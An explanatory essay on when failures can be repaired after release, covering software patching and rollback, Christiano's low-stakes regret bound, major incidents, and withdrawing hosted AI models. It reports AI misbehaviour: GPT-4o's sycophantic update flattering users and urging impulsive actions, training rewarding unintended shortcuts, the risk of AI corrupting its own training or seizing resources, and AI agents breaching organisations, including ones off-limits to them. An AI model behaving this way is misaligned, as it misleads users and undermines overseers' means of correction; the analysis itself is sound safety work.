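# Which AI failures can be repaired after release: patching, rollback and irreversible harm

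## How software teams came to accept defects that reach users

Software companies repair their products while people are using them, either with a patch, which removes or blocks a fault, or with a rollback, which returns the product to an earlier version. As patches and rollbacks became faster, many companies stopped treating the release date as their last chance to catch a mistake. They merged testing departments into engineering teams, moved much of their security work there too, and accepted that some faults, called escaped defects, would pass every check and reach users.

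Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can likewise leave safety to a separate group with the power to hold up a release, or embed it in the teams that train models and build products. The software precedent favours embedding, provided that developers can also repair AI failures after release. Sometimes they can, for instance by withdrawing a faulty model, but they cannot withdraw a stolen copy. How far the precedent applies to AI depends on why embedding worked for software.

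### Security moves into the product team

Programmers have long repaired software after it fails. Lipner's history of software security in *The Security Development Lifecycle* starts with the "penetrate and patch" of the 1960s, when programmers closed a hole after someone had used it to break into a system. Forty years later, critics accused Microsoft of doing much the same thing. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative*, Swoyer (2002) reported a complaint from Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research firm IDC, that the company kept patching whichever program had failed and never reconsidered the architecture that let attackers in.

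Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, sent a memo headed "Trustworthy computing" to all full-time staff on 15 January 2002. In Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), the engineer Michael Howard recalls spending two hours explaining security flaws to Gates shortly before. In the memo, reproduced in full in The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002), Gates wrote that when engineers had to choose between new features and security, "we need to choose security". He praised the teams that had worked around the clock on fixes, but he wanted designs that produced far fewer faults and fixes that reached customers automatically. A fix that customers must find and install themselves protects only those who do so. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*, a slide that cites the New York Times, 7,000 Microsoft programmers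 stopped development that February for security training.

This led to the Security Development Lifecycle, which senior management approved around 2004, according to Lipner in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the process. A central security group assigns each product team an advisor, the "security buddy", who stays from the first plans until release. During design, the team draws up threat models, which set out what an attacker might want and how they could get at it. Programmers then scan their code with tools that spot common mistakes, feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks, and review the code manually. Engineers take a security course every year. Microsoft kept the central group small so that the people writing the product stayed responsible for its security. This is embedded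 safety work, meaning security, quality or AI safety work that product or training teams do themselves.

The central group kept only the Final Security Review, which it carries out two to six months before a product is complete to judge whether the software is ready for customers. Lipner and Howard do not expect the reviewers to find every remaining flaw. If the reviewers find many, the team should go back to whichever earlier stage ought to have caught them, as well as fix the flaws found.

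Lipner and Howard also doubt that anyone will ever ship software free of vulnerabilities, because attackers keep inventing new methods. So the product ships with rarely needed features turned off and as few privileges as possible, to limit the harm when someone eventually finds a flaw. After release, staff issue updates and work out how each flaw got through. In *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, Howard still told readers that they would never reach zero vulnerabilities.

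The early results were good. In two years Microsoft issued only one security bulletin for the web server in Windows Server 2003, and it concerned a component that the default installation leaves out. But Lipner and Howard say it is too early to draw firm conclusions. They compared new versions with old ones, so other changes in those years could account for part of the improvement.

### The separate tester disappears

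Gergely, a former Skype engineer, writes in *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)* that Microsoft usually had two developers for every test engineer; his own team in 2012 had twelve developers and six testers. A developer would finish a feature, a tester would find a fault the next day, and the ticket would go back and forth between them. This was too slow for web teams that wanted to release daily, so they quietly had testers write product code and made developers test their own code. In mid-2014 Microsoft ended the separate test engineer role, and it cut many testing jobs in that summer's layoffs.

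The model was apparently Bing, Microsoft's search engine. A Bing tester had already written, in Microsoft's *Testing in the Bing Cloud*, that he no longer saw himself as the only gatekeeper for production, the live system that customers use. *Continuous Deployment Current and Future Challenges* (Alex and Murphy, 2018) reports that by 2018 the team behind Bing's interface was making more than 100 changes a day. Under this practice, which engineers call continuous deployment, small changes go live as soon as they pass the checks instead of waiting for a big release.

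*How we approach testing VSTS to enable continuous delivery* (2017), by Microsoft vice president Brian Harry, explains why his large team changed how it tested software. A full run of the old tests took most of a day, sorting out the false alarms took hours more, and fixing tests that a legitimate change had broken took days or weeks. Developers had little reason to write code that was easy to test, because testing was someone else's job. The team merged the developer and tester roles and threw away tests that had taken eight years to build. By 2017 it was running about 20 million tests a day.

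By then Amazon had joined development to operations, the work of keeping a service running. In *A Conversation with Werner Vogels* (2006), its chief technology officer told Gray that each service belonged to one team, which designed, built and operated it: "You build it, you run it." Vogels credited this with better quality, because developers dealt every day with their own software and the customers who used it. Some defects still escape however hard a team tries, partly because, as Vogels noted, Amazon could hardly build a second Amazon, with the same customers and data, to test on.

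In *Don't Call My Baby Ugly*, which was online by January 2015, Microsoft's internal IT department told engineers that it is "ok if there are bugs that slip through", because few customers would encounter them and the team could switch the feature off.

### One release, step by step

Suppose an online shop changes how its checkout page converts prices between currencies, and the new code rounds some amounts wrongly.

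The programmer submits the change, and automated tests run before it joins the main code. Harry's team at Microsoft sorts its tests into four levels. The first two, tests of a single piece of code and tests that also need a database, run on every change. The third level is slower and runs all day against an installed copy of the product, with stand-ins for awkward parts such as the login. The fourth is a few tests that run against the live service. In the shop's case, no test tries Japanese yen, which have no decimals, so the fault goes undetected.

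The next step is a staged release, in which the team gives the new version to a small share of users or tasks and expands that share if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft's engineers call this "flighting" and release first to their own team, then to volunteer testers, then to everyone. The old version keeps running alongside the new one.

Meanwhile the team monitors the new version through telemetry, the measurements that a running program sends back, such as error counts and completed orders. Amazon's staff also watch complaints to customer service, which Vogels calls an early indicator that they have done something wrong. At the shop, an engineer sees that customers paying in yen are abandoning their orders.

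The quickest remedy is a feature flag, a switch that turns off the new code while the rest of the program keeps running. Without one, the team can roll back by reinstalling the previous version. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* notes that this is harder if the update also changed a database. The Microsoft IT author prefers to "fix forward", which means sending customers back to the old version temporarily, correcting the new code and releasing it again.

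Some days later the team holds a blameless postmortem, writing down what happened, in what order, and why the checks missed it. The team doesn't look for a culprit, on the theory that people who fear punishment leave out details needed to prevent the next failure. In this case the team will probably add a test for currencies without decimals. The shop refunds anyone who overpaid, which more or less undoes the harm.

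### The error budget

A team that accepts faults needs some idea of how many it can accept. Google's engineers use an error budget, which they explained in the 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. They start with a target, such as 99.9% availability over 30 days. Thirty days contain 43,200 minutes, so the service can be unavailable for 43.2 minutes, which is its error budget. As long as some of the budget remains, developers can make faster or riskier releases. Once they have used it up, they stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again. Google's engineers see little point in aiming for 100%, because users' own phones and internet connections fail far more often than a service that is already close to it.

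Staged release lets a team make more mistakes within the same error budget. If a faulty version takes ten minutes to notice and five to reverse, releasing it to every user uses 15 minutes of the budget, which allows two such mistakes a month. If only 5% of users have it, and the team counts failed requests instead of total outages, the same mistake uses 0.75 minutes, and the budget allows 57.

An error budget counts every minute of failure as equally bad and resets when the period ends. That is a reasonable approximation for a checkout page, but it would make little sense for a single failure whose harm outweighed years of good service.

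### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known data on whether teams that release quickly have fewer failures come from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme at Google Cloud. DORA has studied software teams for more than a decade, according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025). Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* lists DORA's four measures: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes fail, and how long it takes to restore service. In 2024 DORA added the share of releases that are unplanned fixes.

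The early surveys found, counterintuitively, that teams that released more often also reported fewer failed changes and quicker recovery. In the 2019 edition, the top group released 208 times as often as the bottom group, recovered 2,604 times as fast, and had a change failure rate one-seventh as high. The exact ratios deserve little weight because respondents chose from broad bands, such as "less than one hour", and the researchers formed the groups from the same measures they then compared. Still, the direction of the results counts against the idea that faster releases generally make software less stable.

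AI coding assistants have disturbed this pattern. The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses, describes AI as amplifying the strengths of well-run organisations and the troubles of badly run ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI increases delivery throughput but often reduces stability. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*, the 2025 report was the first edition to link AI use with higher throughput. Harvey told TechTarget that the improvements it measured were not huge.

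Entrepreneur cites data from the vendor Faros AI on about 22,000 developers. The chance that a merged change would cause an incident more than tripled over two years, and developers merged 31.3% more changes without any review. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to cope with the volume. Even at a constant failure rate, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of failures that someone has to reverse.

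DORA's findings are correlations in survey data. The same people report how they work and how well it goes, and a rich company with good engineers may do well on every measure for reasons unrelated to release speed. Playtech points out that the researchers did not show that AI-written code causes more failures. The greater number of changes may partly explain the failures.

### Why embedding was tolerable

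Companies may have been able to embed security and quality work in development teams because defects that reached users were cheap to repair. If so, the case for embedding is weaker where repair is slow, expensive or impossible. That would help explain why aviation, where a fault can kill people before anyone corrects it, kept independent checks.

Microsoft's history is consistent with the idea that teams accept defects more readily when they can reverse them quickly. Its web teams, which released daily and could reverse a change just as quickly, were the first to drop the separate tester role. Gergely remarks that Windows and the Surface tablets still need a different approach to quality from online services. For security flaws, which attackers can exploit before a patch exists, Microsoft's 2005 process kept a final review by people outside the product team. But the web teams may also have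 had the best automated tests and the closest contact with users, so quick reversal may not be the main reason they dropped testers first.

Harry's team ran 20 million tests a day, which suggests that automation may simply have replaced the testers. But this automation depended on defects being easy to repair. Harry writes in the Microsoft post that his team could not really rely on testing in the live service without staged release.

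Vogels would credit ownership, since a developer who has to fix the service at night has a good reason to write it carefully. The blog post *Werner Vogels* quotes him as writing that the best way to automate operations is to make developers run what they build. If ownership is the explanation, embedding might still work where repair does not. But developers with ownership learn from failures, so both the team and its users have to survive the first few.

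Software companies may also have accepted defects because they did not pay for most of the harm. Software licences commonly disclaim warranties and cap damages, and courts have often upheld these terms. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), the supreme court of Washington State enforced such a cap against a building contractor who blamed a software fault for a bid that was $1.95 million too low, which left the contractor with most of the loss. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and will shift some of this cost to vendors for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

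All of these explanations could be true, and DORA's surveys cannot separate them. Automation and ownership, as Harry and Vogels describe them, both depended on a team being able to notice failures, reverse them and learn from them. Easy repair seems to have been necessary for successful embedding, even if it was not the whole cause.

### Models, weights and agents

Programmers write a conventional program line by line, so they can usually trace a fault to particular lines. An AI model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers learned in training, often many billions of them. To train a language model, developers have it predict the next word or part of a word in a stretch of text, then adjust the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, and a fault may have no single place where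 an engineer could correct it.

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, people or a program score them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This strengthens whatever earns a high score, including shortcuts the designers of the scoring never intended.

A plain chatbot returns text, while an AI agent can also take actions through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a database. Software around the model carries out each action and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. This loop can repeat for hours. An agent's mistake can therefore delete a file or complete a payment, as well as produce a wrong answer.

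A hosted model runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for trouble, filter requests, alter the weights or restore an earlier version, much as Amazon can with a page of its shop. A downloadable model, also called open-weight, is released as a file that anyone with a copy can run and alter on their own machines. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

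## The conditions under which repair after release limits damage

A fault in a released product can do harm before the team repairs it. The amount of harm depends on how bad the fault is, how many people are using the faulty version and how long the repair takes.

### The damage sum

A simple sum puts these together:

damage = harm per hour × share of users exposed × repair time + harm that nobody can undo

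Harm per hour means the harm the fault would do in an hour if every user had the faulty version. Repair time is the time from the first harm until the fix is running everywhere. It includes detection (noticing the fault), decision (choosing a fix) and rollout (getting the fix onto every affected machine).

The multiplied part covers harm that builds up while the fault lasts and that the company can make good later, such as overcharging. The last term covers deaths, leaked secrets and other harm that remains after the fault is gone. Irreversible harm can also build up over time, but sometimes all of it happens in the first minute, too soon for even a very fast repair to prevent it.

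Suppose a fault does 1,000 units of harm an hour at full release and the team takes four hours to fix it. The damage is 4,000 units. If the team had released to 1% of users first, the damage would have been 40 units, even with the same fault and the same tests.

The figure of 40 assumes that the team notices the fault as quickly with 1% of users as with all of them, which may not be true. Suppose detection took three of the four hours because engineers start investigating after 30 complaints, and a full release produces ten an hour. With 1% of users, one complaint arrives every ten hours, so the thirtieth arrives after 300 hours. By then the fault has done 3,000 units of harm, the same as in three hours at full release. Staging reduces harm only in the final hour, from 1,000 units to 10, which brings the total to 3,010.

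Staged release works best on faults that a team can recognise from a few cases. Telemetry helps because engineers can compare the crash rate among the 1% of users who have the new version with the rate among everyone still using the old one, without waiting for complaints.

### Faults too rare for a trial

Staged release can't catch a fault that doesn't occur during the trial. Suppose a fault occurs on average once in a billion tasks. In a trial of a million tasks, the chance of seeing it is 0.1%. The company sees no fault and releases the product to everyone, and users give it 10 million tasks a day. After 100 days, it has carried out a billion tasks, and the chance that the fault has occurred at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000, or about 63%.

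One failure in a billion would be an excellent rate for a checkout page, but if a failure could kill thousands of people, the absence of failures in the trial was almost no evidence that the system was safe.

If an AI system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n tasks without a failure, a team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. A million failure-free tasks put the rate below about three in a million, which still allows up to 30 failures a day at 10 million tasks a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion failure-free tasks, or 300 days of public use at that volume.

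The rule also assumes that the tasks in the trial resemble the tasks that come later. Attackers violate this assumption because they look for the one input in a billion that works and then send it repeatedly. Testers can also search for dangerous inputs, as Microsoft's programmers did when they fed their software malformed data, and so do better than the rule suggests. But this kind of search doesn't establish a clear limit on the rate of failures that the testers didn't think of.

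### Christiano's low-stakes setting

If some faults will always get past a trial, a developer might plan to keep correcting the system while it is in use. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want), described when this would be enough. He called a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it.

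In his formal version, an AI system receives a series of inputs and produces an output for each. Three quantities matter:

- T is the total number of decisions.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that a single decision can cost. More exactly, it is an upper limit on the difference in expected value between one output and another, on the assumption that the system acts as people want from then on.
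- k is the latency, the number of decisions that pass before developers can put a system trained on the results of one decision back into use.

ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. It corresponds to harm per hour times repair time in the damage sum, but with time measured in decisions instead of hours.

Christiano's goal is for the system to do almost as well over all T decisions as an aligned system would have done. He wants the shortfall, called the regret, to be at most O(ρk√T), where the O means "up to some constant factor". If one decision can lose at most 1 unit and retraining lags 100 decisions behind, then, ignoring the constant, the regret over a million decisions is at most 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions it is at most a million units, or 0.01 per decision. The limit on total regret keeps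 growing, but the limit per decision shrinks towards zero because √T grows more slowly than T.

Slow retraining weakens this guarantee considerably. Regret can never exceed ρT, which is what the system would lose by making the worst possible choice every time, and the bound is lower than that only when T is greater than k². If retraining takes ten times as long, the system has to make a hundred times as many decisions before the bound falls below ρT.

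In a low-stakes setting, developers don't have to foresee every situation. A model that did well on its training examples may do badly when the inputs change, a problem called distributional shift. The model then does badly for a while, developers add the new cases to the training data, and the model adapts. The online shop did something similar when it added a test for yen. Since no single mistake does much harm, the total harm during the adjustment is small compared with the value of the system over its lifetime.

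None of this helps if a single decision can destroy everything at stake. If V is the value of everything at stake, then ρ equals V and the regret bound becomes Vk√T, which is never less than V, so the guarantee does not rule out even the worst outcome, losing everything. Collecting more data does not help either, because the system may make the fatal decision before anyone has an example to train on. This is a one-shot failure, meaning one whose first occurrence does unacceptable harm that no later fix can undo.

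Even for low-stakes decisions, Christiano argued for the bound but did not prove it for neural networks, which include today's AI models. Mathematicians have proved a √T bound for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights, on convex problems, where a process that keeps going downhill can only get stuck at the lowest point. When training neural networks, it can get stuck in many other places. Christiano replied that if training falls short of the best possible model, it would do so for an aligned model too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He thought the experiments he knew of broadly agreed with this, and said he would change his mind if other experiments did not.

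Christiano's argument also assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision was. Nobody has one, and the facts needed to judge some decisions emerge years later. He therefore adopted a weaker aim, a system that does as well as an aligned one would, as far as anyone can judge at the time. For a company repairing a released system, the difficulty of judging decisions means that failures can take a long time to detect. Christiano also warned that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of minor decisions that nobody understands.

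### Three questions about a failure

The damage sum and Christiano's model both rest on assumptions. Repair time is finite only if the developer can restore a working system. The last term of the sum is zero only if someone can remedy the harm. Patching and retraining both require the means of correction, which are the people, access and machinery needed to notice a fault, stop the system and change it. Christiano made this last assumption explicit when he required that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly or seize resources from people.

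This gives three questions to ask about any failure:

- Can the system be restored?
- Can the harm be undone?
- Do the means of correction survive?

The online shop's rounding error, which never affected the engineers or their off switch, meets all of these conditions. Many well-known software failures did worse on at least one of them.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, ran a faulty program for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The source is the US market regulator's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

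Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange and had written new code for its router, the system that sent its orders to the market. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had traded, and it never tested whether the function would still stop when it should.

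From 27 July, Knight's technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time. They missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked their work. Knight learned very little from installing the code in stages, because the servers had no customer orders from the exchange's programme to process until it opened on 1 August.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it did not register that the customers already had their shares. Knight's engineers tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. A rollback is safe only if the old version works under present conditions, and this one could not handle the reused flag correctly. From 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million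 trades in 397 million shares.

Knight had some chance of detecting the fault earlier. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected it to anything that would stop the orders.

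Knight's engineers had access to its system throughout and could restore it, but they had no written instructions on when to disconnect it from the market. Fixing the code did not reverse the trades, which left Knight holding unwanted positions worth more than $6.6 billion. The price swings also gave some other investors a worse deal and some a better one. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, so a meeting to discuss the problem would have cost more than most companies can afford. Only an automatic cut-off would have kept the damage small.

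### WannaCry and CrowdStrike

Unlike the engineers at Knight, who did not know what to fix, Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw that WannaCry exploited on 14 March 2017, 59 days before the attack began on 12 May. WannaCry was a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next) that encrypted the files on Windows computers and demanded a ransom. Despite the patch, it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted around a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, where staff had to cancel thousands of appointments.

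WannaCry also shows that harm per hour can change, although the damage sum treats it as constant. Each infected computer searched for others to infect, so the harm grew while people were still working out what was happening. A British researcher slowed the worm the same day by registering a web address that it checked before running, though he did not know beforehand that this would stop it. Organisations with good backups could restore their files, but many without backups lost theirs.

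On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its protection software, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million machines had received it, by Microsoft's estimate. Many of them crashed every time they started up, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to go to each machine, start it in recovery mode and delete a file, and on encrypted disks they first had to find the recovery key. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. By CrowdStrike's count, it took about ten days to get 99% of the affected systems running again.

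CrowdStrike took little more than an hour to detect the fault and decide what to do, and nearly all of the repair time went to rolling out the fix. It sent updates of this type to all its customers at once, and only introduced staged release for them after the incident. If it had sent the update to 1% of the machines first and stopped there, each affected machine would have taken just as much work to repair, but there would have been about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million.

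The faulty update had also prevented CrowdStrike from reaching the machines over the internet to repair them. The repair succeeded because people could still reach the machines in person.

### Stolen data and missing backups

When attackers steal personal data, a patch prevents the next theft but doesn't remove the copies they already have. Whether the harm can still be limited depends on whether the data can be replaced. A bank can issue new cards, and a company can require new passwords. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Fingerprints can't be reissued, so the agency couldn't undo that harm even if it fully restored its computers.

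Some criminals deliberately attack the systems that victims need for recovery. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Kutscher writes that ransomware groups no longer just encrypt a victim's files, and that in 2025 they also deleted backups from cloud storage and attacked the systems that control who can log in. A victim that has lost both its files and its backups must either pay the ransom or rebuild from nothing.

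Detection is the weak point in repairing damage from spies, because they try to stay hidden. Kutscher describes malicious software on network devices that survives a restart and the usual clean-up. In some cases the intruders stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time anyone notices, the record of how the intruders got in has gone and nobody can be sure that a repair is complete. He recommends keeping logs for longer. He also recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter, under a separate login system from the rest of the company, because a backup offers little protection if an attacker can delete it with the same stolen password.

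### The Brotli flaw

Sometimes programmers repair a fault without realising how serious it is. A great many programs include a copy of Brotli, a free Google library that compresses data, mostly web traffic. IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) reports that when Brotli received malformed data, it treated the error as a request for more data and kept adding bytes to a storage area with room for eight. The extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory, which an attacker could exploit to crash the program or perhaps take it over.

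A Google engineer corrected the flaw in Brotli's source code on 27 February 2026. iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js* (2026) reports that he described the change only as one to "detect and report invalid stream earlier". Google did not release a version of Brotli with the correction until 21 October, 236 days later, after OpenAI had come across the flaw while testing its own defences. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI attributed the delay to the maintainers not recognising the change as a security fix.

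The fix was public for those eight months, but the companies that used Brotli had received no warning. An attacker could have found the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. The companies seem to have been lucky. Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) describes attacks in the week after the disclosure, using exploit code that was public by then, but mentions none before it.

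The October release only began the rollout. iTnews lists Slack, Signal and Discord among the programs that include their own copy of a browser engine containing Brotli, and each needs its own update. Cybernews' *Google Brotli flaw exposes cloud environments at scale* (2026) reports that Ubuntu and SUSE, two widely used versions of Linux, still had no fix several days after the release. Node.js, a popular system for running web services, has fixed the versions it still supports. Anyone on an older version will have to upgrade or, as a stopgap, refuse data compressed with Brotli.

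It is hard to tell how dangerous this delay is. The security company Wiz found affected software in 91% of the cloud environments it examined, but not all of those environments were necessarily open to attack. A program is at risk only if it decompresses data that an attacker can supply, as the security firm Rapid7 pointed out, according to Help Net Security. Experts also disagreed about how well the public exploits worked. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, had seen no exploit that reliably took over a machine, whereas the threat intelligence firm ELLIO said it had confirmed that one did.

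### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

The WannaCry attack came about two months after the patch, which was typical of the time. Google's analysts measured an average of 63 days between a patch and the first exploitation in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was minus 1 day, and they estimate minus 7 for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, before the patch came out. Zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, pull this average down, so the 2025 figure doesn't mean that every patch arrives a week too late.

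Organisations are taking longer to install patches. SecurityWeek (2026) reports, from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38%. But the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than the year before. If attacks begin a week before a patch is released and an organisation takes 43 days to install it, the organisation is exposed for about 50 days. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of incidents.

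Attackers exploited only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, according to Google's analysts in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). But the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between January and August, from 5,045 to 10,740. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025.

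AI may be responsible for part of this increase. A patch reveals where the fault was, so an attacker can compare the program before and after, work out what input would have triggered the fault, and attack everyone who hasn't updated. This used to take a skilled person days or weeks, but AI agents can now do much of the work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes most of the growth in exploitation to flaws that were already public, and calls it "possible" that attackers are using AI to exploit them faster. Its summary makes the stronger claim that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

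The clearest case is an attack on PaperCut, a program that manages office printers. The attacker, using AI agents, began work four days after PaperCut's security advisory in August 2026 and broke into a real victim's system less than four hours later. GreyNoise, the security firm that investigated the campaign, counted 440 compromised installations in 48 countries in *Agents Gone Wild*, and 11 organisations that were compromised within 26 seconds. An organisation that installs patches once a month has no realistic chance of patching before an attack this fast.

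The agents were fallible. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026), they stole login details from 280 victims but gained full control of the network at only 12. They also broke into organisations in Russia and China, which the attacker had listed as countries to avoid. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* adds that a firewall blocked at least one attempt, and that one campaign doesn't show that attackers exploit every new flaw within four hours.

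Attackers may not need to see a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about, and whose AI agents found it well before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but if it is common, maintainers can no longer safely discuss a flaw among themselves for weeks while they prepare a fix.

Still, AI can't explain most of the long decline since 2018. The average had already fallen below zero in 2024, before AI agents could run a campaign like the one against PaperCut. Kutscher writes that even in 2025 the great majority of successful break-ins came from ordinary human and organisational failures. Some of the more dramatic figures are also doubtful. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reports the Zero Day Clock project's average of under 20 hours, then refers readers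 to an argument that the number may not be very relevant.

AI can also help defenders find flaws sooner. OpenAI's tools identified the significance of the February change to Brotli, which its maintainers had missed. But finding a flaw sooner doesn't get the patch installed any sooner. After an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, Help Net Security reported that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of the disclosure and five more groups were doing so within a week. Cloud companies can often fix a flaw in their own live service before anyone outside hears about it. When customers run the software themselves, attackers can start targeting the slowest to update as soon as the patch is public.

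## Withdrawing a model or restoring an earlier one

Unlike the maintainers of Brotli, a company that hosts its own AI model can repair it without waiting for anyone to install an update.

### What the developer of a hosted model can change

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) recommends that developers of the most advanced models prepare to restrict access quickly, because tests before release will miss some dangers. The options it describes range from blocking one user to cutting the power to part of a data centre.

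Limiting access is the fastest change because it doesn't alter the model itself. The developer can block an account, cap the number of requests per hour, turn off a feature or close the model to everyone. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose customers use agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company cuts the hourly limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. Some limits could take effect automatically, a safeguard Knight Capital lacked, when a failure moves too fast for people to meet and decide what to do.

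The developer can also edit the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives with each conversation. This needs no training and takes effect almost at once. But models follow instructions imperfectly, and one new sentence can have unintended effects.

Input and output filters usually take longer to update. Most are smaller AI models, called classifiers, that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A developer can make a filter stricter in minutes, but training it to recognise a new kind of attack requires examples and tests.

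Replacing the weights is generally the slowest repair. A developer that has kept an earlier version can load it back onto the servers within a day or so. Training a corrected version takes longer and may not remove the fault.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

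OpenAI traced the fault to reinforcement learning, in which it combines several reward signals that score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness and safety. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. It had also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

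Automated tests of the updated model's behaviour generally looked good before release. So did an A/B test, a small staged release in which the company compares users' reactions to the old and new versions. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though nobody flagged sycophancy specifically. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this was the biggest mistake. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), he compares OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of an outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality.

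The A/B test was very unlikely to catch this fault because it measured the update partly by users' thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A larger trial would probably have produced the same wrong result with a smaller margin of error.

OpenAI monitored early use over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that the update needed correcting. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. It was complete about five days after the first users received the update, and detection took roughly three of those days. Sycophancy probably takes longer to detect because people who enjoy flattery have little reason to report it.

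OpenAI could restore the earlier model, and the fault never threatened its ability to correct the system. But restoring the model did not undo the harm to anyone who had quit a job or stopped a medical treatment with the chatbot's encouragement. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on bad advice, and the number would be hard to find because some of them would have done the same thing anyway.

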